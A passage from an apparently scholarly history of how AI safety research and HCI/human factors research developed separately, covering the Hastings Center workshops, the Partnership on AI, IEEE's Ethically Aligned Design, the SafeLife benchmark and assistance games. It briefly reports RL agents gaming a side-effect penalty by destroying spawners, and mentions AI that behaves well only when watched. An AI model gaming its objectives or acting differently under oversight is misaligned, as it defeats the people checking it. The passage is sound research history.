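Wallach and colleagues listed "problems arising in the coordination of humans and computational systems" among other issues the workshops discussed. They returned to it briefly in a passage on accident investigations, which can reveal how hard it is to coordinate pilots, autopilots and air traffic controllers. They also drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", in which a tightly connected system fails even though nobody has done anything wrong. None of the volume's six essays is about coordination, and neither Woods nor Cummings wrote any of them.

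Carla Gomes and Selman, both computer scientists at Cornell, came nearest in an essay on trust. Their group had developed software to help officials compare proposals for about 300 dams in the Amazon basin. The software finds the plans that cannot be improved on one measure, such as energy, without doing worse on another, such as fish migration, and experts then explore the trade-offs on screen. Gomes and Selman argued that people will never fully follow such analyses and will need other grounds for trusting them. They considered the chess program Deep Blue more trustworthy than AlphaZero, although AlphaZero is stronger. Deep Blue searches every line of play to a certain depth, so it can avoid any forced loss within that depth. AlphaZero relies more on a neural network's evaluation of a position, which might have a blind spot that nobody has found.

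This is a good argument about which machines deserve trust. Human factors researchers had run experiments since the 1980s on a different question, whether people actually trust the right machines, but Gomes and Selman cited none of this work.

At the third workshop, participants spent much of a day discussing a personal digital assistant more capable than Siri, a case HCI researchers would have recognized at once. Such an assistant might pay bills, screen calls and arrange meetings with other people's assistants. The participants worried that it might also pester strangers on its owner's behalf or join other assistants in manipulating the stock market. One technical problem Russell listed in his essay was how to weigh the risk of acting wrongly against the bother of checking with the user first. Horvitz had treated the same trade-off in 1999, with a formula, a working program and users, but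 Russell did not cite him. Russell proposed to derive the assistant's behavior from his own formal model, in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it does not know. He wrote that this style of interaction is "quite difficult to produce by other means", a claim to which an HCI researcher at the workshop would probably have objected.

### Governance and the three recommendations

According to the slides, the last workshop would deal with practical problems that "lay foundations for solving the control problem". The assistant fitted that description, but the participants also discussed governance. At the first workshop, Wallach and Marchant had presented a model they had been developing since 2013, in which a coordinating committee would track everyone's efforts to govern a new technology and point out gaps, without replacing any of those efforts. At the third, Wallach suggested an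 international congress in 2020 or 2021, and the participants unanimously told him to hold it sooner.

The first of the report's three recommendations was to convene that congress by November 2019. It had the most momentum, since 70 people from companies, governments and other organizations had attended a planning meeting in New York in September 2018. The second was that universities should train scholars who combine AI with social science and ethics, and that foundations and governments should fund research centers for them, including some devoted to building human values into computers. The third was to study the effects of AI one sector at a time, starting with health care. HCI researchers could have contributed most to the third, because Wallach and colleagues wanted doctors, nurses and patients to take part.

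None of the recommendations is a research agenda shared by safety specialists and HCI or human factors researchers, and no one outside the project's circle signed them. The essays show the same separation, since no AI researcher wrote one with an ethicist, although the point of the project was to get them to work together. Two of the six essays have two authors. One pairs computer scientists from the same university, and the other pairs Wallach with Marchant, who were already working together before Puerto Rico.

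The organizers held a public event in New York in December 2016, where three participants spoke, according to The Hastings Center's announcement, *Can We Keep Artificial Intelligence Safe, Controllable, and Beneficial?* They later presented the recommendations publicly in New York and at Yale. The journal issue is harder to find. The project page, The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines*, links to a video, a summary and the full recommendations, but not to a journal. The final report is still marked "DRAFT" on every page.

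### A network as the main result

Wallach and colleagues claimed that the project's "major output" was helping to create a worldwide community concerned with AI safety and ethics, but wrote that the workshops' part in the changes of those years was "impossible to measure". After the first workshop, Wallach had told Kumar that its most valuable results would be "hard to quantify". He was more confident at the New York presentation of the findings, transcribed in the Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), where he said that the first goal, bringing the fields together, had "clearly been achieved".

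The organizers offered some evidence of the workshops' effects. Havens, who ran the IEEE's ethics initiative, said that the first workshop taught him a great deal and introduced him to people who then helped the initiative. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who came to all three workshops, helped to found a conference on AI, ethics and society, which covered topics including law, economics and philosophy and had 62 papers in its first year. A long discussion of children and AI at the third workshop helped to inspire a project by UNICEF and the World Economic Forum. These are real outcomes, and the three tests would miss most of them, but they connect AI researchers with ethicists, lawyers and officials rather than with people who study how users and operators behave.

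Russell gave the most striking example when he told the New York audience that his Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley came about "partly as a result of the workshop", because some participants had connections to foundations. The Open Philanthropy Project made a large grant for the center shortly after the first workshop, and its program officer Daniel Dewey is on the list of participants. But Dewey and Russell had already written the research priorities together, and Russell's group had developed its basic idea and found its first funding before the workshop. A conversation in Garrison may still have sped up the grant.

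Nearly everyone who vouched for the network had organized or attended the workshops, and the final report follows only participants whose influence grew. Many of these people would have met anyway, because interest in AI ethics was rising everywhere between 2016 and 2018. Still, calling the effect "impossible to measure" is premature, since fifty names are few enough to look up. The claim would gain support if people from different fields who had never worked together began to publish or raise money together after April 2016, more often than similar people who had gone to Puerto Rico but not to Garrison. It would also gain support if safety researchers who heard Woods or Cummings speak began to cite research on how people supervise machines. The claim would look weak if most of the partnerships were older than the workshops, or if participants branched out no more than their colleagues did.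 Woods and Cummings would be good people to ask, because the absence of fields like theirs prompted the project, yet its conclusion mentions neither of them.

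## Charters and publications of the Partnership on AI and the IEEE ethics initiative

Unlike the Hastings Center workshops, the Partnership on AI and the IEEE ethics initiative ran for years and set up standing groups on particular subjects, so their members had far more time to notice they were working on the same problems. Both also published enough to show what each group had been reading.

### Who joined the Partnership on AI

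A group of technology companies announced the Partnership in September 2016, three months after the Pittsburgh workshop. Its first co-chairs were Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, according to *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016). The other leaders included Francesca Rossi of IBM and Yann LeCun of Facebook, who are both on The Hastings Center's list of participants. The Partnership on AI's *About Us* lists the founding companies as Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Six people from nonprofit organizations joined the board in 2017. The companies paid dues, and foundations gave grants.

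The Partnership on AI had members from both communities. When Data & Society, a research institute in New York, joined in 2017, it listed OpenAI as an existing partner and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as a new one. DeepMind had a safety team that would soon write about agent alignment, and Microsoft, IBM and Google all had HCI research groups. The ACM also took part. Vicki Hanson, an HCI researcher who was the ACM's president in 2016, welcomed the Partnership at its launch, as did Bostrom. Hanson later worked on one of the Partnership's publications.

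### Two founding texts

The Partnership divided its work into six themes: safety-critical AI; fair, transparent and accountable AI; AI, labor and the economy; collaborations between people and AI systems; AI's influence on society; and AI for social good. Safety and collaboration had separate headings from the start, as they had in the 2009 panel, but the founders' descriptions of these two themes were closer to each other than anything in the panel's report.

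The founders gave health care and transportation as examples of areas for safety-critical AI. They wrote that tools that supplement or replace human decisions must be "aligned with the ethics and preferences of people who are influenced by their actions". Under collaboration, they described a physician making a diagnosis and a driver avoiding a crash. They wanted people to know how confident an AI system was, and they wanted AI systems to "work with people to resolve uncertainties about human goals".

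A system must find out what people's preferences are before it can act on them. The first text states a requirement, and the second describes part of a method for meeting it, in the same two industries. Horvitz's LookOut had asked the user when it was uncertain about a goal. Russell's group at Berkeley had published its formal model of a machine that must learn what a person wants only months before the Partnership's launch.

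The texts differ on whose goals count. The collaboration theme covers the people a system works with, while the safety theme covers everyone its actions affect. A self-driving car, for example, can ask its passenger a question but not a pedestrian stepping off the curb. A good research question for the two groups to share would have been how far conversation with a user can settle what a system ought to do for other people.

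### The safety group's charter

The Partnership started the two groups at different times. According to the Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters*, the first three groups worked on labor, fairness and safety, and had more than 150 members between them. The safety group's co-chairs were Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft. Kapoor already had experience in HCI research. His 2010 paper with Horvitz and others, written for the main HCI conference, was about letting people steer a machine classifier.

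The Partnership on AI's Safety-Critical AI working group first met at Microsoft's offices in San Francisco. The Partnership's *"Safety-Critical AI" Working Group launches in San Francisco* lists the projects under consideration: a toolkit for engineers, an assessment of existing safety-critical systems and more open-source collaboration.

The Partnership on AI's charter *Safety-Critical AI* describes safety as both an urgent short-term question and a pressing longer-term one. It raises the questions of who defines what it means for a technology to be safe, and how users and regulators should influence developers' choices. The group also promised to "incorporate study of human factors in our considerations of AI safety". No other safety group in this history had offered in writing to study the subject of human-centered AI.

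The promise comes last in a list of topics, after attacks on machine learning systems, ways of measuring safety, computer security and data sharing. The members did not say who would keep it. Their list of possible products included recommendations, datasets, benchmarks, test environments and contests, but no study of users or operators. Machine learning researchers already knew how to make benchmarks and run contests, so those would probably get done first.

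### Thirty-six questions about collaboration

The collaboration group first met in November 2018. Amber Story of the American Psychological Association and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony co-chaired the group, which had about 30 members from companies, universities and civil society. Its main product was the Partnership on AI's *Human-AI Collaboration Framework and Case Studies* (2019).

The members had found that they each used different rules of thumb to think about collaboration, so they wrote a list of 36 questions for developers and policymakers to ask about any system that works with people. Eleven questions concern the collaboration itself, twelve the situation, nine the AI system and four the person. The group prescribed no correct answers and expected people to disagree. Seven writers then each answered the full list for one kind of technology.

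Question 7, "Are the human and the AI system's goals aligned?", is the closest the group came to the safety program's subject. The table lists the seven answers.

| Case | Writer | Answer to question 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | Claire Leibowicz, Partnership on AI | Yes: the system "is hoping to help the user", who hopes to get help |
| Mental health chatbots | Yoonsuck Choe, Samsung | "Yes" |
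| Intelligent tutoring systems | Amber Story, American Psychological Association | "I'm not sure what the AI's goals would be." |
| Assistive computing for people with motor neuron disease | Lama Nachman, Intel | "Yes" |
| Drawing tools for artists | Philipp Michel, University of Tokyo | "Yes" |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | Bendert Zevenbergen, Princeton University | "Yes (detecting anomalies in bodies)" |
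| Autonomous vehicles | In Kwon Choi, Samsung | "Yes, if safety is ensured", which is "a large contingency" |

Six of the seven writers answered yes, one of them conditionally. Most seem to have been thinking of the purpose people built the system for. Safety researchers would have asked what the system's training or programming rewards, which can differ from that purpose. A company may want its tutoring program to teach, but if the program selects whatever raises scores on its own quizzes, it may drill pupils on the quizzes. Story's doubt about what the AI's goals would be is a better start on that problem than a plain yes.

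The most interesting alignment problem in the document appears in a case study, although its writer saw no conflict of goals. Nachman's laboratory had worked with Stephen Hawking on his communication system, which used word prediction to spare him more than 90% of the typing. Nachman described a more ambitious system that would listen to a conversation and propose whole sentences for a person who could no longer speak. The user might choose a sentence because it was quick, even if it wasn't quite what they meant. If the system treated that choice as approval, it would propose more sentences like it, narrowing what the user could easily say. Nachman proposed letting the user flag the sentence so that the system could ask about it later, when there was more time.

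Researchers who train AI on human feedback constantly face this difficulty, because a person's choice reflects what was convenient as well as what they wanted. The problem would have made a good joint project, since Nachman had a concrete example, a possible remedy and a user with motor neuron disease who was already working with the laboratory.

Question 11 was about how much agency the person and the AI each have. Choe answered "Full (but isn't this always the case?)" for the chatbot's user, whereas AI safety research starts from the worry that people might not always have full agency. Leibowicz also thought that the user of a virtual assistant had full agency, since anyone can switch the device off or get rid of it. Nachman was less sure. A user who dislikes the proposed sentences can always type something else, but typing takes so long with this disability that the user has less agency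 in practice. AAAI's 2016 warning about systems too fast to monitor raised the same difficulty, since people may formally have control but be unable to use it in time.

Choi rated the passenger's agency as moderate and the autonomous vehicle's as high, and mentioned several deaths between 2016 and 2018 in accidents involving partly automated cars. Yet none of the 36 questions is about how a person would notice that the system was failing, or how long they would have to take over. Human factors researchers routinely ask those questions, and safety researchers need the answers too.

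The answers are the writers' opinions, and some admitted they had little to base them on. Leibowicz did not use a virtual assistant. Zevenbergen thought it would take interviews to find out how much users of the imaging system cared about privacy. The Partnership quoted a software engineer who expected the questions to be useful, but did not report any test of whether teams that used them built better systems.

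The writers drew on research about tutoring and empathy in chatbots but cited no papers on alignment. The virtual assistants case includes a bare link to a 2000 human factors paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which contains the ten-level scale of automation that Shneiderman later wanted to replace.

### A review of research on trust

For its second project, the collaboration group reviewed 78 articles on trust between people and AI. The Partnership on AI's *Key Insights from a Multidisciplinary Review of Trust Literature* (2019) thanks nine evaluators. Four of the nine were known mainly for HCI: Hanson, Bran Knowles of Lancaster University, and Rachel Bellamy and John Richards of IBM. No one known mainly for HCI had been at Asilomar, Pittsburgh or Garrison. But none of the evaluators came from OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute.

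The group collected the articles through an open call to its own members, so the collection reflects what about 30 people already knew and thought relevant. Two reviewers then sorted the articles by theme, using the abstracts. The Partnership on AI's *Human-AI Collaboration Trust Literature Review* lists 61 articles on understanding trust, 50 on promoting it, 29 on the person or thing being trusted and 13 on the effects of trust. An article can count under more than one theme.

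The two reviewers chose the same main theme for only 48% of articles, and agreed on 69% when either a main or a secondary theme counted as a match. The 48% is weak agreement, because two people picking at random among four equally common themes would agree 25% of the time, and more often if some themes were more common than others. The totals are therefore rough at best, but the review's conclusions are mostly about assumptions in the articles and don't depend much on the sorting.

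The main conclusion was that most of the articles treated more trust as better. They tended to assume that explaining an AI system would show that it deserved trust, and that people would then use it. The Partnership on AI disputed both assumptions. Simplified explanations of how a system works had not generally increased trust, and people often use technology they do not trust. The reviewers proposed the more modest goal that people be able to judge which AI to trust and for what.

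This fits well with the essay by Gomes and Selman for The Hastings Center, which discussed which machines deserve trust but not whether people can tell. The reviewers had the opposite gap. They warned about AI designed to win trust for a malicious purpose, such as malware that imitates a close friend's writing, but did not discuss a system that nobody designed to deceive but that learns to behave well only when people are checking. Safety researchers consider this among the most serious cases, and it would make the reviewers' modest goal much harder to reach.

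### SafeLife, a test for side effects

In late 2019 the Partnership's safety program released SafeLife, a computer game for testing whether AI agents cause harmful side effects while doing their tasks. The Partnership's *Introducing SafeLife* gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Its owner does not want it to step on the cat, rob the grocer or crash the stock market to lower the price of beans, but nobody could list every such action in advance. Amodei and colleagues had raised the same problem using a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase, and Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) made the problem possible to measure.

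The game takes place on a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical toy from 1970. Each cell is either alive or dead, and all cells update together at each step. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes alive. A living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbors or more than three. Some patterns stay still, some repeat, and others grow chaotically when anything disturbs them.

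Wainwright and Eckersley added an agent that can move around the grid and create or destroy living cells next to it. The agent earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal area and one point for each red cell it removes, and loses the points again if its work comes undone. If *V* is the point value of the board, the reward for a step from board *s* to board *s*′ is

*R* = *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

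Reaching the exit earns one more point. Green patterns are worth nothing, but they are fragile and often lie in the way. Some boards also have "spawners", which keep producing random yellow cells. A safe agent would finish its task and leave the green patterns alone, even though it had never learned that they mattered.

Scoring the damage is harder than it looks, because the board may change whether or not the agent does anything. Wainwright and Eckersley compared two futures. When the agent had finished after *t* steps, they let the board run on for another 1,000 and recorded how often each cell held each color. Then they took a fresh copy of the starting board, let it run for *t* steps with no agent, and recorded the next 1,000 in the same way. The side-effect score for a color is the "earth mover's distance" between the two records, which is the least work needed to rearrange one into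 the other. Moving a living cell a distance *d*, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, costs

tanh(*d*/5).

By this formula, a shift of one square counts as about 0.20, a shift of five squares as about 0.76, and creating or destroying a cell as 1. Wainwright and Eckersley used the score only for testing. An agent trained on it could learn to protect green cells without learning to avoid side effects in general.

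They trained some agents on the reward alone and others with an added penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives averages over 100 boards for each task, with ten attempts at each board. Scores are fractions of the maximum possible, and "penalty" means one point off per changed cell.

| Task | Performance without penalty | Performance with penalty | Green damage without penalty | Green damage with penalty |
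|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns on a static board | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Remove patterns from a static board | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Build patterns near spawners | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Remove patterns near spawners | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

On static boards, the penalty worked fairly well. It cut the damage by roughly a third and reduced performance only a little, although the agents needed more time. Doubling the penalty cut the damage further, but the builders completed only 27% of their task and usually ran out of time.

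Near spawners, the penalty made the agents that removed patterns more destructive. Their score for damage to the yellow cells was 0.09 without the penalty, about what chance variation alone would produce, and 0.87 with it. The penalty counted every new yellow cell as a change from the starting board, so the agents learned to destroy the spawners. Amodei and colleagues had predicted much the same for their cleaning robot. In another task, where agents only had to find the exit, a penalty a tenth as strong reduced the share that succeeded from 64% to 6.7% without making them any safer.

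SafeLife let researchers use a repeatable experiment to test an argument about an imaginary robot. Alex Turner and Neale Ratzlaff, who had both tried early versions, helped test a different penalty on SafeLife boards in 2020. This method penalized agents for changes in their ability to achieve an unrelated, randomly chosen goal. The agents avoided many side effects with a modest loss in performance.

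The charter's promise to study human factors had no effect on this work. The boards have no people on them, although the Partnership on AI's *PAI Research Promotes Responsible Collaborations between People and AI Systems* urged readers to think of AI systems as "technologies embedded into people's lives". Wainwright and Eckersley wanted a side-effect score that "aligns with human intuition", but they did not ask anyone about their intuitions. An HCI researcher could have shown volunteers recordings of the agents, asked them to mark the damage, and compared their marks with the score before anyone trained more agents.

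None of the paper's 27 references is to HCI or human factors research. The nearest is a Berkeley paper on whether robots should always be obedient. Wainwright and Eckersley came upon the handover problem in a footnote. One way to define side effects is to compare what an agent does with what would happen if it stopped acting at that moment. They pointed out that, by this definition, an agent driving a car might decide that taking its hands off the wheel was the least disruptive action. Human factors researchers have long known that stopping is not automatically safe, and they could have supplied many real cases.

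Wainwright and Eckersley's benchmark for side effects did not include human subjects, which was reasonable for a first benchmark. They deliberately chose a problem simple enough to measure, and their planned extensions included boards with several agents. The weakness was in the Partnership, where Eckersley worked by 2019 and which had also brought together Nachman, Hanson and the rest of the collaboration group. The two programs published within a few months of each other, but their acknowledgments have no names in common. In 2021, the Partnership's website still used the founders' wording, which presented safety and collaboration as separate themes.

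### The IEEE committee on advanced AI

More than 100 people, including specialists in safety and in design, contributed to *Ethically Aligned Design*, a volume of recommendations for engineers that the IEEE ethics initiative released for public comment in December 2016. Eight committees each wrote a chapter. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, who had spoken in Pittsburgh six months earlier, chaired the committee on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities) and superintelligence.

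In its seven-page chapter, the committee warned that unintended behavior becomes more dangerous as AI systems become more capable, and that safety may be hard to add later. It compared this to the programming language C, whose designers saved memory by storing text in a way that left programs open to a kind of attack still common decades later. HCI researchers similarly argue that usability is hard to add once a product is finished.

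The committee recommended that developers build systems that accept being shut down or modified, and that help their operators do this when it is difficult. It also called for better tools to let operators understand a system's reasoning. HCI researchers test whether such tools help operators. The committee expected its recommendations to need "both theoretical and practical research" but did not mention experiments with operators. It cited Bostrom, Amodei and colleagues, the Berkeley group and several MIRI researchers, but nobody from HCI or human factors.

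The chapter just before it came from the committee on design methods, later chaired by Raja Chatila and Corinne Cath. Work on this subject in HCI dates back to the 1990s, when Batya Friedman and others began developing ways to build human values into design. On the chapter's last two pages, the methods committee discussed software components whose workings developers do not fully understand, including neural networks. It recommended recording these components' decisions, with something like an aircraft's flight recorder. Two or three pages later, the committee on advanced AI asked for ways to see inside AI systems. Neither passage refers to the other. The methods committee also proposed an independent body to check products, while the advanced-AI committee wanted review boards inside the organizations that build AI, perhaps following standards from the Partnership on AI.

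The chapter on embedding values came closer to combining the two communities' concerns. Its committee wanted designers to identify the norms of the particular community that would use a system, build those norms in, and check whether the people and the system were compatible. Starting from a real community of users was unusual in writing about alignment in 2016. The chapter's list of issues included the right level of trust and outside evaluation of "value alignment." Rossi later chaired the committee with Bertram Malle, a psychologist who studies how people judge robots.

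### The chapter missing from the 2019 edition

IEEE released a second version in December 2017, according to its *EADv2 Feedback*, and called the 2019 volume the First Edition. The table compares their chapters.

| Chapter | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Embedding values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced AI: safety and beneficence | Yes | Yes | No |
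| Personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Economics and humanitarian issues | Yes | Yes | Sustainable development instead |
| Law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affective computing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Well-being | No | Yes | Yes |
| Policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classical ethics | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed reality | No | Yes | No |
| From principles to practice | No | No | Yes |

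The 2017 version combines the two subjects most fully. It kept the chapter on advanced AI and added chapters on affective computing and well-being. The 2019 volume lists John Sullins and Joanna Bryson, who had described the 2013 panel on existential threats, as chairs of the affective computing committee. The committee's central recommendation in that volume is that AI systems should not harm people by amplifying or dampening their emotions. The well-being committee, under Laura Musikanski and John Havens, wanted developers to measure success by how people's lives go, as well as by profit. Affective computing and well-being both bear on what goals an advanced AI should have. For example, a system that learns from users' reactions may learn to change their moods instead of helping them. But each committee wrote its own chapter, so the volume is more a collection of separate contributions than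 a joint research agenda.

The initiative also led to formal standards projects, which tend to outlast a book of recommendations. IEEE's summary of the 2017 version lists projects on transparency, fail-safe design, nudging and measures of well-being. Safety engineers and human factors researchers could both work on fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. No listed project has superintelligence or general AI in its title.

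IEEE's 2019 volume *Ethically Aligned Design* omitted the chapters on advanced AI, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (the new name for mixed reality). In the acknowledgments, the organizers said they had left out all three "for timing reasons". The three committees were still working, and their chapters could appear in the book or elsewhere after passing IEEE's review.

That explanation is believable. If the organizers had wanted to remove speculation about superintelligence, they would have had no reason to drop mixed reality as well. But "timing" doesn't explain why these three chapters were late, and the chapter on advanced AI had already appeared in two versions. A stricter review for the First Edition may have slowed it down. The acknowledgments show no sign of a quarrel, and Mallah was still on the initiative's executive committee.

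The omission still mattered because IEEE presented the First Edition as a key reference for engineers, teachers and policymakers. The edition has 22 pages on well-being and 20 on affective computing, but it mentions the initiative's committee on the safety of advanced AI only in the acknowledgments.

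## Experiments on human-AI cooperation at Berkeley

At the University of California, Berkeley, researchers who studied AI safety and researchers who studied users wrote papers together, whereas IEEE's committees covered the two subjects in separate chapters. The Berkeley researchers also gave a person and an AI agent a shared task and recorded how well the pair did, which none of the meetings had done.

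### A safety center with a robotics lab

Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, mainly to help establish AI safety as an academic field. Its staff considered Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority they knew of. They expected the center to study values, specifically how a machine could learn them from text and video, how to handle vague terms such as "health", and how to weigh one person's interests against another's. The topics they listed did not include how people use or supervise machines.

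The center's investigators had a wider range than that list. Tom Griffiths was a psychologist and cognitive scientist. Anca Dragan, like Horvitz, belonged to both human-centered AI and AI safety. She had a doctorate in robotics and ran the InterACT Lab, which works on algorithms for human-robot interaction, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People*. Human-robot interaction is related to HCI and has its own conference. One of Dragan's early papers was about how a robot should move so that a person watching can tell what it is about to do. Her biography on Underline, a site for conference talks, lists AI alignment as one of the lab's core problems since it began. She later took leave from Berkeley to head AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

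### The assistance game

Two months before the launch, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the model that researchers now call an assistance game, in which an AI helps a person whose goals it must learn. Russell was the last author.

They pointed out two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behavior. A robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts the goal as its own will want coffee, when it should want the person to have coffee. Programmers can fix that easily. A harder problem is that the method assumes people act as if nobody were learning from them, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot how to make it. A person who was teaching well would show the robot where the spare coffee is, and a robot that was learning well might ask about "the button with the puffy steam symbol".

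The game has two players, a human and a robot. It begins with a random draw of a starting state and of a hidden parameter *θ*, which encodes what the human wants. The human sees *θ* and the robot does not, but both know how likely each value was before the draw. At every step both see the state *s* of the world and choose actions, *a*ᴴ for the human and *a*ᴿ for the robot. Both then receive the same reward,

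*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*).

The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Because the human and the robot share the reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, so nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this with an example about office supplies. Suppose a woman values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If she thinks only about her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her turn, but a robot that expects to be taught will make 50 of each, worth 50. If a paperclip is worth *θ* to her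 and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*, she should make one of each whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, the 92 staples she would otherwise end up with are worth 92(1 − *θ*) = 51, the same as 51 of each.

Their experiment simulated the humans with a program that steered a robot around a grid under 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. The robot learned the preferences better when the program toured the valuable areas than when it went straight to the best one and stayed there. The theory lets both players agree on their strategies before the game starts, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality". Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) followed up with *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which presented a much faster way to solve such games that no longer required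 the human to be perfectly rational.

### Coffee or tea

Under this model, the robot should ask its owner a question when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the bother of asking. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants coffee and a 40% chance that the owner wants tea. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong drink is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.1 for the bother. If the robot acts at once, it should make coffee, for an expected value of 0.6. If it asks and the owner answers truthfully, it always makes the right drink, for a value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Asking is better until the robot is 90% sure of one drink.

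The owner can also help without being asked. If putting the teapot on the counter takes effort worth 0.02 and the robot understands the hint, their shared payoff is 0.98. The hint works only if the robot treats it as a message. A robot that expects people to act as if it weren't there might instead conclude that somebody was tidying the cupboard.

### Horvitz's rule for waiting, asking and acting

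Horvitz had worked out much the same rule in 1999 for LookOut, his calendar assistant. He gave a utility to each of four outcomes, since the program either acts (*A*) or does not, and the user either has the goal (*G*) or does not. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utility of acting is

*p* · *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*A*, ¬*G*),

and the formula for waiting is the same with ¬*A* in place of *A*. Setting the two equal gives the threshold for LookOut described earlier, *C*/(*B* + *C*), with *B* the gain from wanted help and *C* the loss from unwanted help.

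Asking the user a question adds a third line to the comparison. Waiting is worth 0, and asking subtracts *q*. If the user answers truthfully and the program then does the right thing, asking is worth *pB* − *q*, while acting is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. Asking is therefore better than waiting when *p* is above *q*/*B*, and acting is better than asking when *p* is above 1 − *q*/*C*. Horvitz's version is more general, because a question can have different utilities for users who want help and users who don't. The table uses *B* = *C* = 1 and *q* = 0.1.

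| Probability that the user wants help | Wait | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −0.05 | −0.90 | Wait |
| 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Ask |
| 95% | 0 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Act |

With these numbers, the program waits below 10%, asks between 10% and 90%, and acts above 90%. The upper threshold matches the one for coffee and tea because a mistake reduces utility by 1 in both cases. If an unwanted interruption does three times as much harm as a welcome one does good, and asking reduces utility by 0.1, then being able to ask raises the threshold for acting from 75% to about 97%.

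### Who sets the payoffs, and who teaches

Horvitz and the Berkeley group both designed systems that assign probabilities to the user's possible goals and choose the action with the highest expected value. They differed on where the values come from. LookOut came with default utilities that users could change, and users who didn't want to think about utilities could set the two thresholds directly. In an assistance game, the payoffs depend on *θ*, so the robot has to learn them from the person. A designer still has to specify the form of the reward and the starting probabilities and, in the coffee example, decide that asking a question lowers the payoff by 0.1. A user tired of questions could raise LookOut's threshold for asking, but the assistance game has no such setting, so the robot would have to infer that its owner was annoyed.

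The Berkeley model goes further than LookOut on teaching. LookOut learned from its users by saving a message as an example of one about scheduling if someone opened the calendar soon after reading it. But Horvitz treated users' actions as evidence about them and did not consider that they might act differently to inform the program. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the same criticism of a 2014 model by Alan Fern and others, which treats the person as part of the environment.

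Horvitz had studied timing, which the Berkeley group left out. An unwanted offer of help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. He timed how long several users read a message before opening the calendar, and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a limit. LookOut used this pattern to decide when to offer help. A designer could add the user's attention to the state of an assistance game, but would need data like Horvitz's to do it well.

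Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite 26 works, but not Horvitz's paper or any other HCI paper. The closest they come is citing Leveson and Turner's investigation of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses, to show that wrong assumptions about users expose bugs. The omission did not harm their mathematics, which came from game theory and robotics. Russell made the same omission in his essay for The Hastings Center.

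Ten years later the two literatures were still partly separate. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistance game for language models that compares the value of asking the best question with the value of acting immediately. They tested it on simulated household tasks, with language models playing all the users. Their program satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It asked fewer when users could easily correct a wrong answer. They cite the 2016 paper and decision theory from the 1960s, but not Horvitz.

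Researchers closer to HCI still use Horvitz's paper as a starting point. Mutlu, in slides for an HCI course, calls it the "foundational framework" for systems that act without being told to. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' control, uses it to justify testing whether assistants ask clarifying questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites Horvitz, the 2019 guidelines, and a 2024 paper, also cited by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, on training language models to ask questions.

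In the assistance game, a question is valuable only because it leads to a better action. But *Is That Clear?* (2026), part of this work, found that people can feel better understood after answering a clarifying question, and become more willing to accept the result, even when it still has problems. In the coffee example, a robot that asks and then makes the wrong drink may get fewer complaints than one that never asked. A designer who judges the value of questions by users' approval would then overestimate it.

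### The Overcooked study

In an assistance game, the robot has to learn what the person wants and also coordinate with them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied coordination separately in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a task whose goal both partners knew. Dragan was again the last author, and she and her coauthors thanked both Russell's center and her lab in the acknowledgments.

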